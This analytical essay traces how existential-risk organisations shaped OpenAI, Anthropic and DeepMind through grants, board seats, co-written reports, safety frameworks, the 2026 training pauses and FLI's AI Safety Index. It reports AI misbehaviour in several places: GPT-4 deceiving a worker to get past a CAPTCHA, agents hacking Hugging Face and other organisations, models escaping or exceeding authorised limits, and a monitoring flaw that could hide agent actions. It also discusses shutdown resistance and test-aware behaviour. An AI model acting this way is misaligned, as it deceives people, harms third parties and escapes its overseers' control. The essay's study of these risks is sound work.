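Open Philanthropy used a grant to gain a role in OpenAI's governance, and was fairly open about it. *OpenAI general support* (2017) describes a grant of $30 million over three years, under which Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw safety and governance. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership in response. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that only studied the risks.

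Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research, work on future policy problems and high-quality basic research. He also hoped to improve OpenAI's connections with groups such as FHI.

Benjamin Hoffman (2017) thought that OpenAI benefited more from the deal than Open Philanthropy did. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, he wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money wasn't important to OpenAI, OpenAI must have been getting something else: the endorsement of a funder trusted by people worried about AI risk, which could help a company recruit.

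OpenAI had existed for over a year before the grant, so the grant can't have created it. Without the money, OpenAI would probably have gone to investors sooner and might have set up its profit-making arm before 2019. It might also have had to drop some expensive experiments. The grant might therefore have slowed OpenAI's commercialisation or sped up its research, but the public evidence doesn't show which.

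The effect of the seat itself is even harder to judge. Open Philanthropy said in advance that it would ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", which is close to the fifth question of the test. Some people in effective altruism have heard that it did, but say that confidentiality agreements prevent anyone from giving details, so the claim is unproven. Open Philanthropy was also not a detached judge of OpenAI, because Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Amodei and Christiano were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this when it announced the grant.

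### The directors who removed Altman

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors (Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) dismissed Altman. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy. She and McCauley were advisers to GovAI, the governance centre that grew out of FHI. McCauley had been a director of a charity that housed several effective altruist projects.

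Many people concluded that fear of extinction had led to Altman's removal. Lichtenberg (2023) reported in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* that the investor was furious at AI "doomers" within two days of the removal. But Andreessen was not present when the board made its decision, and he had been arguing against such people for months.

The directors gave a different reason, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Toner later said that he had withheld information, and that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not worry about product safety or the pace of development. The new board had an interest in that conclusion, but Toner's own explanation also begins with a loss of trust.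 Safety was still part of her explanation, because she said that some of what Altman told the board about safety procedures was inaccurate.

The vote would have failed if either of the two directors with ties to the organisations' circle had not supported it. This shows that the circle had gained real power over a developer, but not that anyone used that power to carry out the organisations' ideas. The other two directors, who had no such ties, voted the same way.

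The power also proved fragile. After the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats. Belfield had expected the bargaining power of AI workers to restrain their employers, but here the workers used it to reverse a decision by a board set up to put safety before profit.

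### Anthropic

Of the three developers, Anthropic has the closest ties to these organisations. Dario and Daniela Amodei founded it in 2021 with several colleagues who had left OpenAI with them. Dario had advised Open Philanthropy, helped to review FLI's first grants and read drafts of Altman's posts about extinction. He was also an early signatory of a pledge, popular among effective altruists, to give away 10% of his income.

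In May 2021 Anthropic announced its first funding round, of $124 million. Tallinn led it, and Moskovitz took part. The next year Sam Bankman-Fried, then a major donor to effective altruist causes and now in prison for fraud, invested about $500 million through his cryptocurrency business. People from existential-risk and effective altruist organisations also helped govern the company. Muehlhauser, the former head of MIRI, sat on its board until 2024. Anthropic also set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company but can choose a majority of its directors. The first five trustees included Christiano and the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, as well as Jason Matheny, who had once worked at FHI. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, joined the staff in 2025.

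Anthropic's leaders don't emphasise these links. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she was no expert on effective altruism and didn't identify with the term. The company had good reason to distance itself from the movement after Bankman-Fried's arrest, so her remark is weak evidence of where its early money and directors came from.

Tallinn's money probably affected how Anthropic's founders could set up the company more than whether it existed. They might have left OpenAI without it, because they disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its direction. They had also led much of the work on GPT-3, and in 2021 investors would probably have backed a team with that record. Google and Amazon later invested far larger sums. But ordinary investors might have asked for more control, and a trust that can appoint most of the board is an unusual arrangement to ask them to accept.

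### The charge that the warnings sped up AI

On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start openai" (text reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023).

Altman was there when OpenAI started, so his account carries some weight. But he wrote this more than seven years later, two months after a public exchange in which Yudkowsky had attacked what companies like his were doing. He added that Yudkowsky might someday deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), a press article reposted under that title, notes that the message could be read as trolling and recalls that Yudkowsky said he cried alone at night after OpenAI was created. The founders'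 emails from 2015 don't mention him. Altman's blog posts show that MIRI influenced his thinking, through Muehlhauser and the thought experiments about boxed AIs, so he was probably exaggerating something true.

The most persuasive version of the charge, which doesn't depend on Altman, is that the organisations told clever and ambitious people that superintelligence was possible, might come within their lifetimes, and would decide the future of humanity. Anyone who believed this, and thought nobody could stop superintelligence, had a strong reason to build it before someone worse did. MIRI itself had reasoned that way in its early years. The organisations' circle then supplied investors (Thiel at the Summit, Tallinn and Moskovitz at Anthropic) and recruits who would accept lower pay for a cause.

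Founders also started new companies partly out of fear of existing ones. Musk and Altman started OpenAI to keep AGI out of Google's hands, and Anthropic's founders broke away from OpenAI. By early 2023 Musk was planning another company to compete with OpenAI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares many of MIRI's fears, begged him in *AI 2* not to, calling the plan "the worst possible thing". These events added competitors and enmity to the kind of race that FHI had modelled.

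Even the safety research may have helped AI developers. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique developed partly through safety research, to turn a language model into a chatbot that millions of people wanted to use.

The most common reply is that all this would have happened anyway. Deep learning started to work around 2012 for reasons unrelated to existential risk, mainly faster chips and larger datasets. Google soon paid $44 million for a company consisting of Geoffrey Hinton and two students, one of them Sutskever. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI's emails show how badly large companies wanted AI researchers. In February 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, told Musk that Facebook had verbally offered one of their colleagues about $1.25 million a year, and that Apple was offering people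 $550,000 in cash. That September Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million.

This is strong evidence that somebody would have built powerful AI, but weaker evidence about when. Companies were hiring AI researchers to improve advertising, search and translation, and most weren't trying to build AGI. Google had capable language models before ChatGPT but was cautious about releasing them. If OpenAI hadn't existed, Google might have stayed cautious for longer.

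Another reply is that the organisations had some effect but a beneficial one, because companies whose founders had never thought about extinction would have been less careful. Karnofsky has defended OpenAI on roughly these grounds, guessing that it takes the risks more seriously than whatever company would otherwise be in its place. Achiam (2023), an OpenAI employee who had opposed commercialising AI in 2019, wrote a week after Altman's dismissal that Altman's record on safety was "far from perfect" but "way better than most alternatives". He disclosed that he stood to gain financially from OpenAI. Both men know the company well, but neither is impartial.

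These replies answer different parts of the charge, and how they balance depends on the numbers. As a rough example, suppose that each extra year of preparation would lower the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. Suppose also that a careful developer lowers it by two points compared with the company it replaced, but only if it builds AGI first, which has a 30% chance. The careful developer then lowers the risk by 0.6 points on average. Bringing AGI forward by six months would raise the risk by half a point, so worried founders and recruits who did that would still have made the world slightly safer, but bringing it forward by three years would raise the risk by three points and leave the world much worse off. One defender of Open Philanthropy's grant guesses that people with effective altruist motives sped up OpenAI's effect on AGI by between six months and three years, so even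 people who accept that range could disagree about whether the overall effect was good or bad.

Dated plans from companies without such founders would do the most to narrow the uncertainty. If Google had already approved a public chatbot or a far larger training run before November 2022, ChatGPT probably brought the race forward by months. If it had no such plans, ChatGPT could have brought the race forward by years. Plans from after the release can't settle this, because by then Google was reacting to OpenAI. Records of which other investors Hassabis approached in 2010, and of any offers that Anthropic turned down in 2021, would show whether Thiel and Tallinn were hard to replace.

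Testing whether worried founders are more careful would require comparing decisions in which caution cost money, such as delaying a finished model while a rival's was already on sale. Comparing companies is difficult because they differ in many other ways, and because Musk founded xAI out of much the same fear that led him to help found OpenAI. Following one company before and after its most worried people leave would be a fairer test, though they may leave because it has already changed. The best evidence on OpenAI's early years would be the board's minutes and Open Philanthropy's planned yearly reviews of the partnership.

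## Release decisions, testing and safety frameworks, 2018 to 2026

Between 2018 and 2023, researchers from existential-risk organisations and employees of AI developers co-wrote three reports on how to keep AI from doing serious harm. Developers later did some of what the reports recommended. They restricted risky models, let outsiders test them, and published policies on when they would stop. Much of this is easy to document because the reports list their authors' employers, but it is harder to tell who influenced whom, since the developers' own staff helped write the advice.

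### A question about openness

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covers what criminals, terrorists and governments might do with AI over the following five years, such as sending personalised scam emails on a huge scale. Its 26 authors came from 14 institutions and began with a two-day workshop in Oxford (Cussins, 2018, *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*). Seven worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), four at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and three at OpenAI: Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei.

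AI researchers at the time published nearly everything, often including their code. Brundage and colleagues asked whether they should sometimes delay or withhold a result, as security researchers do until a company has fixed a flaw. They didn't recommend a rule, but listed options for others to study:

- assessing the risks of research in sensitive areas before publishing it;
- letting customers use a system through a central provider without getting a copy;
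- sharing some results only with trusted organisations;
- borrowing practices from other fields with dangerous research, such as biotechnology.

They also warned that companies might use security as an excuse for commercial secrecy, and wanted anyone who withheld research to explain why in public. They were firmer in urging developers to do a lot of red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

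OpenAI publicised the report as joint work. OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (Clark, Page and Amodei, 2018) mentioned selective sharing and risk assessment before publication as possible solutions. OpenAI had therefore endorsed both ideas, at least as possibilities, a year before it had to decide what to do with GPT-2.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would withhold the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. The model had learned by predicting the next word in text from eight million web pages. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or produce spam and abuse in bulk. The company called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was the right one.

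OpenAI then released the model in four sizes over nine months, an approach it called staged release. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Main reason for going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker version |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train something similar |
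| August | 774 million | OpenAI had found little misuse and many good uses |
| November | 1.5 billion | Readers found its text only slightly more credible than the previous version's |

In the meantime, four academic groups studied the larger versions under a legal agreement. They had to send OpenAI any paper for a safety review 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. One group, at the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy, jihadism and two other ideologies. In November OpenAI reported that its detection software recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which wasn't reliable enough to use alone.

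OpenAI also monitored online forums for signs of misuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019) found people discussing it, but none who seemed able to carry it out. They admitted that they were much less able to observe governments or sophisticated criminals.

The day after OpenAI announced that it would withhold the full GPT-2 model, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that language researchers had reacted mostly negatively. Some claimed that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI only wanted media attention. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI on the grounds that AI research can't continue sustainably unless researchers consider how people will use their models.

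By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that the model could be replicated. The company Hugging Face, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, followed OpenAI's cautious approach and released their own models in stages.

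No widespread abuse is known to have followed the full release, so OpenAI's fears about this model were probably premature. The delay gave people some practice at holding back a model, but it depended on nobody leaking the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022, and somebody leaked it 12 days later.

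### How much of this came from the 2018 report

The report and the GPT-2 decision were closely connected. Miles Brundage, the report's lead author, had moved from FHI to OpenAI. He, Clark and Amodei wrote the GPT-2 announcement with four others, and the group thanked Allan Dafoe of FHI for comments on a draft. Solaiman and her co-authors thanked Haydn Belfield of CSER and Luke Muehlhauser, who had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). OpenAI's approach also combined two of the report's options, delay and selective sharing.

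Three of the people who made the case for withholding GPT-2 had also written the report, so it hardly matters that the text of the announcement doesn't name it and the reference list of OpenAI's longer study omits it. A stronger reason to doubt the report's influence is that OpenAI was thinking about becoming less open before the report existed, as Ilya Sutskever's 2016 email to Elon Musk shows. OpenAI would probably have held something back anyway. The report and Brundage's move more likely influenced how it did so, with outside researchers involved and the reasons made public.

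OpenAI didn't repeat the GPT-2 experiment with GPT-3. In 2020 it let customers use the new model over the internet but kept the model itself, much like the central provider in the 2018 report. This made misuse easier to stop and brought in revenue, and OpenAI gave both as reasons. A company has reason to adopt a profitable practice without outside advice, so GPT-3 is weaker evidence of influence than GPT-2, even though the practice has lasted much longer.

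### From principles to checks

By 2020 many AI companies had published ethics principles that outsiders could not check. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) urged developers to make claims that other people could test against evidence, such as a statement that a named outsider had tested a model before release, rather than a promise to take safety seriously. The report had 59 authors, including ten at OpenAI, five at FHI and three at CSER. Three of its ten recommendations have since become familiar parts of developer practice, though not always in the form the report proposed.

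Red teaming spread furthest. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, more than 50 outside specialists tried to make it do harmful things. But red teams were already routine in computer security, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledged taking several recommendations from that field, so OpenAI could have adopted the practice without their influence.

Bounties, which are payments to people who find flaws, took longer. OpenAI's bounty programme, started in April 2023, covered ordinary software bugs but not tricks for getting harmful answers out of a model. Anthropic began paying for some of those tricks the next year. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that hundreds of people have taken part. Anthropic also built an automated system to attack its own safeguards against biological weapons. In October 2026, it announced that a comparison had shown the system meeting the company's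 goal of matching or beating the bounty hunters.

Third-party audits have made the least progress. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended only a task force to study how to run and fund them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed audits during a staged release, with a neutral body choosing who gets early access. If developers made that choice, auditors who published embarrassing results might expect to lose access to the next model. Outside testers now examine many important models before release, but developers still mostly choose the testers and set the terms.

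The 2020 report also brought together people who later did this work themselves, though they might have done so anyway. Elizabeth Barnes, then at OpenAI, later founded METR, the evaluator that did most to start safety frameworks. Logan Graham, then at Oxford, later led Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities.

### Testing for extreme risks

Google DeepMind led the work on the third report, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). Ten of the report's 21 authors worked at DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. Only Shahar Avin of CSER was at one of the six organisations. Another five had given FHI as their employer on one of the earlier reports, including Dafoe, by then at DeepMind, and two who were by then at GovAI, FHI's offshoot. Avin, Dafoe and Clark worked on all three reports, and Clark had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic by the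 third.

Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to find out whether a model could cause extreme harm and whether it was inclined to. Their examples of extreme harm included tens of thousands of deaths and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, among them hacking, deception, helping to make weapons, and copying itself to other computers. They said developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if it had enough of these capabilities to cause extreme harm, without waiting to see whether the model or its users behaved badly.

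They suggested investigating a model's inclinations by checking whether it resists being shut down, and cited the off-switch game paper from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and Orseau and Armstrong's paper on interruptible agents. Neither paper gave developers a method they could apply directly to a language model, but the two helped add resistance to shutdown to the list of things to test for.

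The paper said that developers should delay a training run, or pause one already under way, if test results were worrying enough. It advised companies not to promise customers or investors a particular model by a particular date, because such a promise would make it harder to stop. It also warned that a model that can tell when people are testing it could behave well only then, and that a developer could train a model to score better without fixing the cause of the bad result.

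### How a safety framework works

A safety framework turns this sort of advice into company policy. The developer describes a dangerous capability in advance, decides which safeguards that capability would require, and tests whether its models have reached it.

A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds if it can substantially help people with only basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic must then have stronger protection against misuse and theft. It first applied these safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule it out.

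The safeguards included separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to make the model harder to steal. One limited how fast data could leave its computers, which would slow down a thief trying to copy the model's enormous file.

The tests also have to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. In its original policy, Anthropic promised to test whenever a model's effective computing power, which also counts improvements in training methods, had grown fourfold. It aimed for warning tests that would go off at about one-sixth of the computing power at which the danger would appear. Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at 60 units, so the warning test goes off at 10. A model tested at 9 units would not set it off, but the next test would come by 36 units and give warning in time. If Anthropic tested only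 after eightfold increases, the next test might not come until 72 units, when the model would already be dangerous.

This works only if the danger grows roughly as expected and the tests measure the right thing. The developer usually chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results itself, and it has the strongest incentive to be lenient when a finished model is ready to sell.

### Who started the frameworks

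The idea came mainly from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI. Early in 2023 the team tested whether GPT-4 could survive on its own by getting money and copying itself to new computers, and found that it couldn't. GPT-4 did, however, persuade a hired worker to help it get past a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models.

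The policies followed within about a year:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 26 September 2023 | ARC Evals publishes its general case for such policies |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks |

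Although Anthropic published first, it credited ARC Evals with originating the approach, which it said had inspired its own policy. Developers have acknowledged few other claims of influence in this field so clearly. But METR isn't one of the six organisations, and its founders had both worked at OpenAI. The six can claim some indirect credit through people and money. For example, Christiano had won one of the first grants from the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

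Google DeepMind's framework has a closer personal connection. Dafoe introduced it with Anca Dragan, a co-author of CHAI's off-switch paper, and their colleague Helen King. They called its tests "early warning evaluations", much like the "early warning system" DeepMind had announced with the 2023 report. The report probably influenced the framework, but its lead author and nearly half of the others worked at DeepMind, so DeepMind was largely following its own research.

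Governments also pressed developers to adopt safety policies, and Britain asked the leading ones to publish theirs before a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. OpenAI announced a week before the summit that it was working on a framework. At a later summit in Seoul, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. By March 2025 METR counted 12 companies with published policies. California has since required the largest developers to publish a framework.

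Such practices may also spread from one developer to another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that after a few did so, other companies became much more interested in the practice, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice only to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals. He also points out that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to take part in the Race to the Top.

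If Amodei is right, an outside organisation can influence several developers by persuading one. Without METR, Britain might still have obtained a written policy from each company, since it was asking for one anyway. Those policies would have been less likely to include named thresholds and a promise to stop.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The original policy committed Anthropic to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic removed this promise in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published goals for safety work and regular reports on risk.

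In April 2025, OpenAI had already added a clause that allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. FHI's race model describes the competitive pressure behind both changes. But a pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, and Anthropic's new policy weakens its pledge in that situation.

Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed the change among his reasons for doubting what Anthropic stood for. Calvin also complained, Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that Anthropic's separate "frontier compliance framework" had no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Amodei replied with his own list of Anthropic's choices, including delaying the Mythos model and filtering out biological information very aggressively. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were costly, but thinks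 other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

This reply shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, which isn't quite what Calvin disputed. Outsiders could hold the company to a promise to stop, but they have to trust it to make voluntary sacrifices. The rest of the policy still has some effect. Anthropic activated part of it in November 2026, shortly before its stock-market flotation, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), relaying a *Financial Times* report.

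### The first "Critical" model

OpenAI's framework has two levels that require special safeguards, High and Critical. In February 2026 it treated a model as High for cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. On 7 August it announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, and two days later it started giving customers access.

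Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI couldn't further develop a model that was still rated Critical after safeguards, or release one that was still rated High. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking abilities and trained the public version to refuse advanced requests. The release was compatible with the idea behind the framework if these safeguards worked, which OpenAI judged for itself.

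The framework influenced what OpenAI did in August. It had a category that required extra protection, and OpenAI restricted its own researchers before Astra went on sale. OpenAI had learned less than a month earlier that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the restriction can't be attributed to the framework alone.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers stopped or delayed work several times in the second half of the year:

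- In August OpenAI paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, linked this to the escape of an unreleased model.
- On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks. Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.
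- In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them got limited internet access through a configuration error. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).
- Later that month it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model hadn't reliably kept within its authorised limits in tests.
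- In November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

The shelved release comes closest to the 2023 recommendations, because a developer tested a model's behaviour, disliked the result and didn't sell it. The longer list is weaker evidence for testing. OpenAI learned how far its agents would go only after they had hacked another company, and its September pause followed another escape. Even so, a company that stops a training run after an accident is doing what developers refused to do in 2023, when FLI asked for a pause.

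METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, reviewed OpenAI's internal safeguards and found several flaws, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions hidden from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards it was using, but neither group had verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times. The review was the kind of outside check that the 2020 paper called for, and it changed at least part of OpenAI's security, but an independent audit would also have checked the repairs.

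### Amodei's plan for pacing

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two training pauses, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps. Developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to that of employees. Democratic governments and industry would jointly control the pace of AI development. The United States would seek agreement with China on safety while continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips.

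Anthropic promised to take the first step on its own, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match it. By the end of November, Amodei had reported that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. Giving evaluators an employee's access lets them see how a developer uses a model internally, which testing only the finished product does not, but the developer could still ignore the findings.

In October Anthropic said that policies against releasing dangerous models might also need to address the speed of research. It planned a framework for this by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). On 30 November Amodei announced a first limit, under which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed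 limit' on AI* describes this as a way to stop AI from improving itself without a pause for people to catch up.

The 14-day wait is probably too short to slow Anthropic much. If the company used each new model in research for six months before the next one arrived, the wait would equal about 8% of that time. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model. The wait does at least give staff and evaluators two weeks to find problems before researchers use a model to help build its successor.

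The six-week delay is a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports Amodei's point that only a few months often separate the leading American companies. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

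Amodei wants legislation to go further by requiring companies to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and by letting regulators block training as well as release. A developer couldn't drop these legal requirements when its lead disappeared, as Anthropic did with its own pledge in February.

### Why the developers stopped

OpenAI's own incidents best explain its training pauses. Each pause came after an escape, OpenAI named the escapes as the reason, and its fixes addressed what had gone wrong. For example, it barred internet access before it restarted training in October. After its agents hacked another company, OpenAI had good reason to stop and look for the cause, whether or not existential-risk research had influenced its staff.

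Pressure from government seems to have mattered less. The Federal Trade Commission was already examining the industry, according to Axios, and this could have made OpenAI more cautious. But President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes", so the White House was not demanding a pause. He signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on 29 September, after OpenAI had stopped training for the second time.

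Fear of lawsuits is a plausible motive, but it is hard to separate from the incidents themselves. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any that were harmed could sue. Another escape would add potential claimants. No public document shows what OpenAI's lawyers advised.

The industry employees' letter of July 2026 may have made the decisions easier, since managers would have found it awkward to carry on as normal afterwards. But there's no sign that OpenAI paused because staff threatened to leave.

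The organisations therefore have a weak claim to have caused OpenAI's pauses, but a better one to have influenced what the company could do once it had a reason to stop. By 2026 OpenAI had a written threshold for dangerous hacking ability and outside evaluators who knew what to look for. The organisations' current and former staff, along with METR and the developers, had helped to develop the ideas of thresholds and outside evaluation. Without that work, OpenAI would probably still have stopped after its agents attacked Hugging Face, but it might have started again with fewer checks.

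Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain, because Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused it. The summer's break-ins may still have led Anthropic to raise its standards. It was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it reasons both to look responsible and not to fall behind. FLI publicly condemned Anthropic that month for racing to build AI that improves itself. The statement may have affected how far the new limits went, but it can't have started the work on them, because Anthropic had announced its plan for a framework on the pace of research a month earlier.

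## The AI Safety Index, which grades developers in public

AI developers mostly judge for themselves whether they have kept to their safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has tried to supply an outside judgement that anyone can follow. Between December 2024 and July 2026 it published four editions of the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades AI companies from A+ to F. FLI hopes public comparison will give companies a reason to improve.

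### From evidence to a grade

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) start with a list of indicators, or topics on which they can collect comparable facts about each company. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. One indicator is whether a company pays outsiders who find safety flaws in its models.

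The staff then fill in a grading sheet for each domain, using company documents, research papers, news reports and results from other researchers' safety tests. They also send each company a survey about matters it rarely discloses, such as its ties to outside testers and how it checks a model before employees start using it. FLI publishes the grading sheets and survey answers with the grades, so readers can see the evidence the panel had.

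Panellists read the sheets for the domains they know best and give each company a letter grade in each. FLI provides a rough scale. In the first edition, a C for risk assessment meant a serious effort with notable limitations, while an F meant the company hadn't seriously engaged. Panellists decide for themselves how much each indicator matters.

FLI turns the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F. It averages the panellists' numbers in each domain, then averages the six domains. For Anthropic in July 2025, this gave

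(2.5 + 2.8 + 2.15 + 1.0 + 3.7 + 3.7) ÷ 6 = 2.64.

A C+ starts at 2.3 and a B- at 2.7, so Anthropic got a C+. The 1.0 was for existential safety, which counts for only a sixth of the total. That weight is odd for an index run by people who fear human extinction, since a company with an F in existential safety and an A in the other five domains would score 3.33, a B+.

### The scores in four editions

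The table gives the overall scores from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* and the July 2025, December 2025 and 2026 editions of its *AI Safety Index*.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
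| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (F) |

These numbers don't form a clean trend, because FLI kept changing what it measured and who did the grading. The number of indicators went from 42 to 33, then 35, then 37. Lobbying counted under transparency in the first edition, under governance in the second, and under information sharing after that. Only Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur served on every panel.

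OpenAI's score rose by 0.78 between the first two editions. Nearly half of the rise came from the transparency domain, where its score went from 0.88 to 3.0. OpenAI could have achieved most of that transparency gain without making any model safer. It had lost marks for refusing to take part in the first survey, and it answered the second. FLI had also moved lobbying, for which reviewers had criticised OpenAI, out of that domain.

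DeepSeek's score is even less stable. It nearly tripled in December 2025 and then more than halved, although the company had no published safety framework in any of these editions and never answered the survey. FLI had admitted in July 2025 that its method was "rather Western-centric", and in December it added an explanation of Chinese regulation to the grading sheets, which may explain part of the rise. By contrast, OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in July 2026 because its score dropped by 0.03.

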